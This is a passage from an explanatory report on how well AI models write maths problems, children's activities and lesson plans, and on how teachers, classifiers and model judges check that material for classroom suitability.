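| GPT-4 Turbo | 237 | 21 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| MATHWELL | 223 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 220 | 34 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| Llama-2 | 210 | 28 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| MAmmoTH | 217 | 60 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| LLEMMA | 122 | 30 | 18 | 5 | 19 | 1 |

For every model, the most common fault was that the problem was strange or unrealistic. MATHWELL and GPT-4 Turbo produced almost the same number of strange problems, 24 and 21, although such problems made up 77% of MATHWELL's inappropriate ones and 55% of GPT-4 Turbo's.

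Christ and colleagues emphasise that only MATHWELL avoided both unsuitable content and problems that were too hard for K-8 pupils, the two faults they consider harmful. But the model could still produce unsuitable content occasionally, even though none was found in 223 problems. If 1% of its problems had unsuitable content, a batch of 223 would contain none about 11% of the time (0.99²²³). At the usual 95% confidence level, the result rules out only rates above about 1.3%.

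The gap between five unsuitable problems and none could also be due to chance. If GPT-4 Turbo and MATHWELL were equally likely to write an unsuitable problem, all five would come from the same model about 6% of the time, which is how often five coin tosses all land the same way.

The evidence is stronger if problems that were too hard also count as harmful. GPT-4 Turbo then has ten harmful problems and MATHWELL still has none, a split that chance would produce only about once in 500 tests. However, MATHWELL may have produced no overly hard problems partly because its maths was easier. Multiplication appeared in 25% of its solvable problems, compared with 62% of GPT-4 Turbo's, and division in 10%, compared with 25%. This would be a drawback for a teacher of older pupils, though perhaps not for one who needs a set of addition problems.

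### What one attempt produced

Many of the programs the models wrote to work out the answers didn't run. GPT-3.5 Turbo's ran 97.5% of the time, compared with about 67% for GPT-4 Turbo, 66% for MATHWELL and 7% for MAmmoTH. Christ and colleagues combined these figures with the teachers' judgements to estimate how often one attempt would produce a good problem with a working program. The estimates were 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 53% for GPT-4 Turbo, 50% for MATHWELL and 4% for MAmmoTH.

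This ranking matters to a developer who relies on programs for the answer key, but a teacher who can work out the answers would care more about the quality of the problems.

MATHWELL also often failed to follow requests for a particular operation. Christ and colleagues generated 100 problems for each of the four basic operations. The share that used only the requested operation was 77% for subtraction, 67% for multiplication, 64% for addition and 44% for division. A teacher who wanted ten division problems would typically have to generate more than 20, before rejecting any for other reasons.

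### Newer models in grades 3 to 5

*EDUMATH* set a harder task, because each problem also had to match a Virginia maths standard and come with a written solution a pupil could follow. Across the study, Christ and colleagues evaluated more than 11,000 AI-written problems for grades 3 to 5.

The main comparison included nine models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5 each wrote 250 problems, and the others wrote 1,000 each. Every prompt gave eight examples for the standard. Google's Gemma 3 27B then judged all the problems, including its own. (The number in a name like this is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

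| Model | Met all four criteria |
|---|---|
| EDUMATH 30B | 94.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 92.0% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 89.0% |
| Qwen 3 30B | 87.3% |
| EDUMATH 12B | 85.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% |

EDUMATH 30B is Qwen 3 30B with a filter that discards problems likely to fail. It clearly did better than Qwen 3 30B alone, but its lead over the three GPT models is small enough to be due to chance.

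EDUMATH 12B began as Gemma 3 12B, the weakest model in the table. Training it on approved problems raised its success rate from 63.9% to 76.2%. Further training on both good and bad problems raised it to 81.0%, and adding the filter raised it to 85.9%. A small model can therefore come close to a much larger one if its developers have enough teacher-checked examples.

These percentages might have been lower if teachers had done the judging. In an earlier stage, 1,372 people who identified as US teachers judged 3,012 problems written by Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta. Only 1,552, or 52%, satisfied both the teachers and Gemma. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 92% for the GPT models, because Llama 3.3 wrote mainly for standards with few or no existing examples and its problems had to satisfy two kinds of judge. Still, it is a reason not to assume that teachers would approve 92%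 of the GPT models' problems.

### The faults that remained

The three GPT models wrote 750 problems in total. The published percentages imply these results:

| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Met all four criteria | 694 |
| Left out an important part of the standard | 20 |
| Had the right answer but a poor or confusing solution | 17 |
| Had the wrong answer | 13 |
| Needed maths from outside the standard | 3 |
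| Could not be solved | 2 |
| Missed the standard entirely | 1 |
| Were inappropriate for the classroom | 0 |

Most of the failures were problems that didn't properly match the standard or had confusing solutions. A teacher who didn't want the worked solutions could probably still use many of the 30 problems that had a wrong answer or a confusing solution.

Two problems from the study contain mistakes that a quick reading can miss. In one, Maria has 235 beads for 6 bracelets, and the child has to work out how many are left over. The answer, 1, is right, but the problem requires division, and it was written for a grade 3 standard on addition and subtraction. In the other, Maria is baking batches of cookies that take 2⅙ cups of flour each. She has 3⅙ cups and needs to know how much more to buy. The fractions look suitable for the lesson, but nobody can solve the problem without knowing how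 many batches she plans to make.

Success also varied with the topic. All of GPT-4.5's problems about elapsed time, patterns or converting measurements met all four criteria, but only 82% of its fraction problems did. Gemma 3 12B did worst on multiplication and division, at 59%. The GPT models wrote only 250 problems each across eight topics, so their results for a single topic aren't very precise. Still, a teacher with limited time would do well to check fraction problems first.

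### Why the harmful content disappeared

Christ and colleagues report that none of the nine models produced problems containing material unsuitable for a school. When a problem was inappropriate, it was strange or needed no maths. They describe this as an improvement on the older models.

Newer models are probably less likely to write about harming people, but the prompts also changed. The 2024 prompt was only a request for a "grade school" problem and a solution. The 2025 prompt included instructions to use age-appropriate language and situations and to avoid harmful language. Those instructions might have prevented some of the unsuitable problems in the 2024 test too.

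The 2024 prompts also included topics such as Batman and the video game Fortnite, which make fighting more likely. The main comparison in 2025 didn't specify a topic, so a model could write about pencils or school trips. In a separate test, Christ and colleagues had each EDUMATH model write 1,000 problems about topics from a list of 188, and the models included the topic in 95.5% and 97.7% of them. But Gemma checked only whether the topic appeared, so this test can't show whether problems about superheroes were more violent.

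Finally, the analysis identified only one main fault for each rejected problem, so it might have counted only the wrong answer when a problem also had an unpleasant story. Gemma could also have missed some unsuitable stories. To find out whether newer models avoid harmful content, researchers could give them the 2024 prompts and topics and have teachers read the results.

### How pupils did on the problems

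The fourth-graders mentioned earlier took part in a study by Christ and colleagues at two elementary schools. Each worksheet had one problem by EDUMATH 30B and one by a human writer. The human-written problems came from existing collections, or a member of the research team wrote one if the collections had nothing on the topic. Teachers checked every worksheet before students received it.

At the first school, the 82 fourth-graders did one worksheet a week for four weeks. Everyone got the same problems, and the AI-written one featured something that teachers thought the class would like. At the second school, 12 pupils in grades 3 to 5 were receiving extra maths help, and each got AI-written problems about their own interests.

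| | First school | Second school |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the human-written problem | 68.2% | 73.7% |
| Solved the AI-written problem | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| Preferred the AI-written problem | 64.0% | 94.7% |

The differences in how many problems the pupils solved were small enough to be due to chance. At the second school, the 12 children completed only 19 worksheets between them, so the gap of five percentage points amounts to one problem.

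The preference for the AI-written problems was much clearer, and all but one of the children at the second school shared it. Children at both schools most often said they liked the topic. This is good evidence that children enjoy problems about their interests, but it doesn't show that AI writes better problems than people. A teacher who knew a child loved Superman could write a Superman problem too. The advantage of AI is that it can do this for 25 children with different interests in a few minutes.

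The paired problems could also differ in more than their topic. On one worksheet, the human-written problem, about collecting milk bottles for a school recycling project, uses 59 words to set up 25 + 20. The AI-written problem, in which Superman collects bones for his dog, Krypto, uses 40 words to set up 15 + 25. Some children may have preferred the AI-written problem because there was less to read. At the first school, about 18% of the answers in favour of the AI-written problem gave as the reason that it was easy.

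The human-written problems aren't a perfect standard either. In one problem from a collection Christ and colleagues used, jawbreakers come in packages of 8 and Sarah eats 20. The child has to work out how many she has left without being told how many packages she bought. The solution assumes she bought 3, which leaves 4 jawbreakers. By the rule used to reject the problem about the Ninja Turtles' pizzas, this one should have failed too.

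### Activities for children aged 5 to 8

Writing for younger children is difficult for models in other subjects too. *eaSEL* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that helps children think about feelings and relationships in the videos they watch. OpenAI's GPT-4 reads the transcript of a children's programme and looks for a useful moment, such as a character apologising or refusing to give up. It then writes an activity in which the child draws a picture, tells a story or acts out a scene.

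Five parents rated 59 of these activities on scales from 1 to 5. They thought nearly all the activities were relevant to the video and encouraged reflection, but their ratings for child-appropriate language were lower. They strongly agreed that the vocabulary was simple enough in only 61% of their ratings. The figure was 64% for sentence structure and familiar topics, and more than 90% for relevance.

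The average ratings for language were still above 4, so most of the activities weren't bad. But the parents found words such as "determination" and "succeeded" that they thought a young child might not know, even though the prompt gave specific instructions for child-friendly writing. One activity begins with a 32-word sentence about a cow that wants to build a nest. The sentence's Flesch-Kincaid grade level is about 13, the first year of college. The app reads its instructions aloud, so the child doesn't have to read the sentence, but still has to remember the beginning while listening to the rest.

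A parent also objected to an activity about a character who tells two others that he doesn't want a romantic relationship with them. The parent thought five-year-olds shouldn't be exposed to ideas about dating. The theme came from the video, which was labeled suitable for children aged 5 to 8. Checking the model's wording wouldn't solve this, because someone also has to decide whether the source is suitable.

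Jocelyn Shen and colleagues then tried the app with 20 children, choosing the videos carefully this time. The children understood the activities without the researchers' help, although four gave very short answers. This suggests the parents may have been too cautious about some of the language. But only one child was five, and the researchers recruited all the families through a large technology company. The app could be harder for other young children.

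Each child watched two videos, one with an activity afterwards and one without, and then retold the story. Words about emotions made up 5.8% of the different words they used after an activity and 4.0% without one. The activity had just asked them to think about feelings, so the difference doesn't show any lasting effect.

### Tools that plan whole lessons

Many teachers use AI tools to produce lesson plans, slides and worksheets as a set. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families and schools, assessed four of these tools: Google's Gemini Teacher Assistant, Khanmigo, Curipod and MagicSchool. It rated the category "moderate risk" overall.

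Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* credits the tools with helping teachers adapt materials and make several versions of an assignment. But its testers found that the tools could present a one-sided view as fact, which neither a reading-level score nor a check for offensive language would detect. The organisation recommends starting from a school's existing curriculum materials and reviewing everything for accuracy, bias and appropriateness before using it. It doesn't report how often the tools produced one-sided material, so its rating can't be compared with the failure rates for maths problems.

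Some faults show up only when someone compares several outputs. According to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025), Common Sense Media asked AI teacher tools for plans to help struggling pupils and varied the names. The tools recommended harsher measures for pupils whose names suggested they were Black. These plans are for teachers, not children, but the same method could reveal stereotypes in school texts. For example, an evaluator could request 100 stories about a girl and 100 about a boy and compare what the characters do.

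A large trial in England tested Aila, a free lesson-planning tool from Oak National Academy, a public body that publishes teaching materials. According to the British government's page on the tool, *Oak National Academy*, Aila uses GPT-4o and retrieves similar lessons from Oak's collection. This gives the model relevant material by human teachers to work from.

The trial of Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, involved 464 teachers of children aged 7 to 11, according to the Education Endowment Foundation's *AI tool reduced primary teachers' lesson planning time by a quarter*. Researchers randomly assigned them to use Aila or avoid it for ten weeks in autumn 2025. The foundation's *Does using Aila, an AI lesson-planning assistant, reduce the time teachers spend* reports that the Aila group spent about 2.5 hours a week on preparation, compared with 3.3 hours for the other group. Independent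 teachers judged the Aila group's resources no worse than the other group's.

This is encouraging for a school that wants to save teachers time, but it is weak evidence about whether Aila's unedited material is suitable for children. Many teachers adapted what Aila produced before using it in class, so the assessment partly reflects their work. The comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial didn't compare AI-written resources with purely human ones.

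Teachers in the Aila group used the tool for only about 7% of their lessons in an average week, and its use declined over the ten weeks. The overall quality of their resources could therefore have stayed the same even if some of Aila's output was poor. A more direct test would be to ask teachers to judge Aila's unedited lessons and record what they would need to change.

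## Who should make the final check: teachers, classifiers or model judges

Most tests of AI-written school texts use teachers' judgements as the standard, yet two teachers who read the same problem often disagree. This makes it harder to measure how good a generator is and to assess automatic checks, which developers train and test on those judgements. The person who knows the class should still make the final decision, but software can do some of the checking first.

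### How often teachers agree

For *MATHWELL*, two or three people judged 1,230 of the 3,234 problems generated for training. They agreed 92.0% of the time on whether the answer was accurate, 84.6% on whether the problem was solvable, and 74.6% on whether it was appropriate.

Agreement on about three quarters of the problems is not far above what two people could reach by guessing. About 80% of the solvable problems ended up labeled "appropriate". Two judges who each said "appropriate" at random 80% of the time would both say yes to 64% of the problems (0.8 × 0.8) and both say no to 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68%.

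A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 0 if people agree only as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they always agree:

Kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.746 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.2

The same calculation for accuracy gives about 0.67, so the judges agreed far more about answers than about appropriateness. The 0.2 is a rough estimate, because Christ and colleagues don't report how often each judge said yes. If the judges approved 75% of the problems, kappa would be about 0.3, and if they approved 85%, it would be close to zero.

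When faults are rare, a few disagreements between teachers can lower kappa a lot, so a low kappa doesn't mean that they are guessing. *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) describes this effect among teachers who rated AI feedback on essays by learners of English. For two criteria, raters found at most two faults in each batch and seldom chose the same ones.

Those teachers also had trouble agreeing on whether weaker learners would understand the feedback. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.39 for upper-intermediate learners, 0.17 for intermediate learners and −0.18 for elementary learners, which is worse than chance. A teacher judging a text for a six-year-old has a similar difficulty, because the child's knowledge is so different from the teacher's.

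Some judges are also stricter than others. When Christ and colleagues compared six models, additional judges reread 417 of the problems. In 80% of the disagreements, the main judge had rejected something that another judge accepted. The judges disagreed about appropriateness on 19.6% of the problems. If the main judge was the stricter one in 80% of those cases too, the others' approval rate would have been about 12 percentage points higher. The same set of problems could therefore score 80% with one judge and 92% with another.

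Christ and colleagues found that their results held when they switched to the other judges' labels, so their comparison between models is more trustworthy than the percentages. Anyone who publishes a "percent appropriate" figure should say who the judges were and how often they agreed. Two such figures are comparable only if the same people judged both tools, preferably without knowing which tool wrote each item.

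*EDUMATH* shows how the wording of a criterion can affect agreement. The first two teachers agreed about appropriateness 77.5% of the time, slightly more than in *MATHWELL*, but about accuracy only 76.6% of the time. *EDUMATH* used different teachers, and it also broadened the definition of "accurate" to require working that was easy to follow. It is better to ask separately whether the answer is right and whether the explanation is clear.

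### Training a classifier on teachers' judgements

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort texts into categories. Christ and colleagues trained one on the *MATHWELL* labels to predict whether teachers would find a problem appropriate. It classified 82.7% of the problems in a test set correctly, but labelling every problem appropriate would have been correct about 80% of the time.

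Balanced accuracy is a more informative measure. It averages the share of appropriate problems that a classifier accepts and the share of inappropriate ones that it rejects, so a classifier that accepts everything scores 50%. This classifier scored 72.0%. It accepted 88.9% of the appropriate problems, which means it rejected about 55% of the inappropriate ones.

Suppose 20 out of 100 problems are inappropriate. The classifier would accept 71 of the 80 good problems and 9 of the 20 bad ones, so the share of bad problems would fall from 20% to 11%. This filtering is useful to a developer, who can easily generate more problems to replace the nine good ones the classifier rejected. But if a teacher handed out the accepted problems unread, about one in nine would still be inappropriate.

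The classifier did worse on problems from other models. It was trained on the output of an early version of MATHWELL, and its balanced accuracy on the six models in the main comparison was only 50 to 64%. It rejected about 13% of Llama-2's inappropriate problems and 12% of its appropriate ones, which is hardly better than chance. A company that changes the model behind its tool therefore has to test its filter again.

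Another classifier predicted whether answers were accurate. It had a balanced accuracy of 53.8% and missed about 85% of the wrong answers. It looked for patterns in the text instead of doing the calculations. Software that solves the problem is a better way to check an answer.

The later classifier from *EDUMATH* was right 79% of the time about whether a problem met all four criteria. This is a better result than the earlier 82.7%, because 39.9% of the labelled problems failed, so accepting every problem would have been right only about 60% of the time.

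Some of this success could come from recognising human writing, because the data included about 650 human-written problems, all labelled as good. But even if the classifier got every one of those right, it must have judged roughly three quarters of the AI-written problems correctly, compared with the 52% it would have scored by accepting all the AI-written problems.

It is less clear how well the classifier predicts teachers' judgments alone, because the labels reflected both their judgments and those of Gemma 3 27B, the study's model judge. Gemma also judged the final comparison, so part of the classifier's benefit there may come from removing problems that Gemma would reject but teachers would accept.

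### Using a language model as the judge

A model judge works from written instructions, so it doesn't need thousands of labelled examples, and it can give reasons for its decisions. *EDUMATH* tested Gemma as a judge by comparing its decisions on 100 problems with those of two people, a team member with teaching experience and an undergraduate education student. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.34 between the two people and averaged 0.30 between Gemma and each person.

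The small difference between these figures suggests that Gemma could replace one of the two people without making the judgements much less consistent. This is a good reason to use a model judge to compare thousands of problems, which would cost too much to check by hand. But both figures are low. It isn't hard to match people who often disagree with each other, and a single rating from Gemma or from one person isn't enough to settle whether a particular problem is suitable. With only 100 problems, the true kappa between the two people could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6.

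A judge can even give the right overall scores without telling good work from bad. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) tested models as markers. On structured questions, the models ranked answers much as human markers did. On essays, the human markers agreed poorly with each other. Giving the models marked examples brought the range of their marks closer to the human range, but they still ranked the essays no better than chance. Similarly, a model judge and a teacher might each approve 92% of a set of maths problems but reject different ones.

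*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) reviews other weaknesses of model judges. They tend to favour their own writing, and a judge that gives the same answer every time may still disagree with people. In one study it describes, a panel of small judges from different model families matched human ratings better than one large judge did. In *EDUMATH*, Gemma judged problems it had written, but any favouritism can't have been very strong, since only the smaller Gemma 3 12B did worse.

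Teachers' comments can improve a model judge. *Auto-Evaluation* (Clark, Dowland and colleagues, 2024) describes how Oak National Academy tested the judge it built for Aila, its lesson-planning tool. GPT-4o rated the wrong answers in multiple-choice quizzes from 1 to 5, giving higher scores to those that were harder to tell from the right answer. Teachers rated 311 of the same questions and explained their scores. They often complained that the right answer was the only positive one, so a pupil could pick it without knowing the subject.

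At first, the judge gave a lower score than the teacher 75% of the time, partly because it overestimated what pupils could do at each age. Clark and colleagues then added the teachers' reasons and some example questions to its instructions. Agreement between the judge and the teachers rose from 0.17 to 0.32 on weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, and the share of scores at least two points apart fell from 50% to 39%. The improvement may be smaller on new questions, because the new instructions drew on the teachers' comments on these same 311 questions.

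The judge was still stricter than the teacher 62% of the time. Clark and colleagues prefer a strict judge to a lenient one because it is more likely to flag possible faults. That makes sense if a teacher reviews the flagged questions, but software that deletes them automatically will remove many good ones.

### An evaluator for reading passages

Learning Commons, whose rubric MagicSchool used to test its tools, offers a model judge for informational texts called the Grade Level Appropriateness evaluator. It released the evaluator in September 2025 and last updated it in August 2026. The evaluator accepts texts of 10 to 10,000 words, ideally under 1,200. It combines the text's Flesch-Kincaid score and word count with a rubric from the non-profit Student Achievement Partners.

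The evaluator returns four things:

- the grade band that could read the text independently
- another grade band that could understand it with help, or if someone read it aloud
- the help those pupils would need, such as a picture or an explanation of certain words
- the reasoning behind the result

For a passage about volcanoes, a model judge might suggest that a teacher of younger pupils explain "magma" first. This suggestion is more useful than a score alone because the teacher can act on it and check the reasoning behind it.

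Learning Commons reported that the 2025 version matched experts' labels on 70 of 86 texts, or 81%. With so few texts, the true figure could be about 72% to 88%. The texts came from CLEAR and the examples published with the Common Core. The Common Core examples are public and come with grade bands, so some of the answers may have been in the model's training data. The evaluator is mainly meant for AI-written passages, and the test didn't measure its accuracy on those.

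The 81% accuracy may no longer apply, because the evaluator has since switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.6 Flash, which could be better or worse at this task. The documentation for the August 2026 version has no accuracy figure.

Even experts' labels can depend partly on AI. According to Learning Commons' *Student-facing Text* page, educators who rated the vocabulary and sentence structure of CLEAR excerpts for related evaluators could see a language model's notes on what pupils in the relevant grade would probably know. These notes may have made the ratings more consistent, but a mistake in them could have misled both the educators and an evaluator based on a similar model.

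On its *Accuracy* page, Learning Commons suggests running an evaluator three times and taking the majority result. If each run had an independent 81% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because a model that misjudges a text once is likely to misjudge it again for the same reason. Learning Commons also advises against using the evaluators for high-stakes decisions without human review.

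Some teachers already have the evaluator in the software they use to write materials. Learning Commons' *Generate, evaluate, and refine* (2026) describes how Eduaide, a company founded by former teachers, built it into an editor that can apply the suggestions with one click. Some teachers also used it to check their own texts. The two organisations report positive comments from teachers, but no figures on whether the texts improved. The teacher has to read the text again after a one-click revision, because the revision is new AI-written text.

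### What parents and teachers say about checking

Many parents worry about unsuitable content but don't always have time to look for it. For *SET-PAiREd*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2025) visited 20 families with children aged 3 to 5 and brought a reading robot that asks questions about picture books. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and parents could edit them before the child heard them.

Eleven parents were concerned that AI might produce content unsuitable for their child's age, such as violence or harmful messages about body image. Six parents said parents should be able to review the material. But six, including one of those parents, said they would use it without review if they were short of time or energy. Others said they would skim it, reuse something they had already checked or not use the system at all.

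The study included only 20 families, and in 17 of them the mother had a master's degree or a doctorate. Parents with less time or less confidence in their own teaching might review even less. Still, the study suggests that a company can't rely on a button asking parents to check the content to protect children.

The parents who did check found faults that a general test could easily miss. One pointed out that a question about front and back legs would confuse a child because the picture showed the animal from the front. Another noticed that a question used the terms "uppercase" and "lowercase", which the child hadn't learned yet.

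Teachers also have to find time to check AI output. Jean Gunderson, the reading teacher in South Dakota, told Schwartz that she spends longer thinking about what she wants than creating the text. Anne Murphy Karabell, who studies early literacy at American University, told Schwartz that teachers should always check it against their own curriculum and look for words children will find difficult.

In the English trial of Aila, the Education Endowment Foundation found the greatest benefits among newer teachers, teachers with less confidence in their subject or teaching knowledge, and those comfortable with technology. The first two groups may also be the least likely to notice a subtle mistake. A school could ask a more experienced colleague to check their AI-written materials, though this would use up some of the time saved.

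### A way to review 200 problems

Oak uses both software and teachers to check the lessons its AI tool, Aila, produces. In *Building AI that's safe for the classroom*, Searle (2025) explains that a separate model checks each lesson without seeing what the teacher asked for. It sorts lessons into four categories: safe, suitable but in need of sensitive handling, too sensitive for AI to write about reliably, and toxic. Oak made this check deliberately overcautious, especially for younger pupils, and the teacher reviews the lesson before using it. Searle doesn't report how often the model misses unsuitable content.

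A school with 200 new maths problems could divide the work in a similar way:

1. Software solves every problem, using a different model from the one that wrote it, and compares the results with the answer key. A person looks at any mismatch and corrects or replaces the problem.
2. Software checks each calculation against the limits in the standard and flags any problem whose reading level is unusual for the class.
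3. A teacher reads 50 problems chosen at random, without seeing what a model judge thinks of them. If three or more are unsuitable, the school changes the prompt or the tool and starts again.
4. A model judge from a different company checks all 200 problems, with separate questions about sense, subject and fit with the standard. Its instructions include problems that the school's teachers have accepted and rejected. Comparing its answers with the teacher's on the 50 problems shows whether its flags are useful.
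5. The teacher reads the flagged problems first, and asks a colleague about any doubtful ones.
6. The teacher reads each remaining problem before giving it to pupils. This can happen a worksheet at a time over the term.

The sample in step 3 measures the quality of the batch, but it doesn't make the unread problems safe. Suppose four in 200 problems are unsuitable, or 2%, which is about the rate teachers found in GPT-4 Turbo's problems in 2024. The table shows what would happen if the teacher read only some of the 200, at 48 seconds each (the average in *MATHWELL*), and removed every unsuitable one among those.

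| Problems read | Time | Chance of missing all four | Unsuitable problems left, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 minutes | 65% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 40 minutes | 31% | 3 |
| 100 | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6% | 2 |
| 200 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 0% | 0 |

Reading all 200 would take about six and a half hours at the slower pace of the teachers in *EDUMATH*, who averaged 117 seconds per problem. Those teachers also had to check the working and the standard, and the first two steps make those checks quicker.

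A batch may contain unsuitable problems even if the sample has none. If the batch had ten, a random 50 would miss all of them about 5% of the time. The limit of three is a compromise. A batch with four unsuitable problems would fail the test about 5% of the time, and one with 16 about 80%. A school that wants to be stricter could start again after finding two, but it would reject more good batches.

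An automatic filter can't replace the final check. If it worked as well as the *MATHWELL* classifier did on its own test set, it would remove about two of the four unsuitable problems, along with about 22 good ones. If it worked as badly as that classifier did on Llama-2's problems, it would probably remove at most one of the four.

A teacher who can't read every problem closely should at least check what each one is about. At ten seconds each, checking all 200 takes about 33 minutes. This could catch a story about hurting someone, though not a subtle fault in the maths. The subject is the priority because a violent or frightening story could upset a child, while an odd question about how many legs a soccer team has will waste a few minutes of a lesson.
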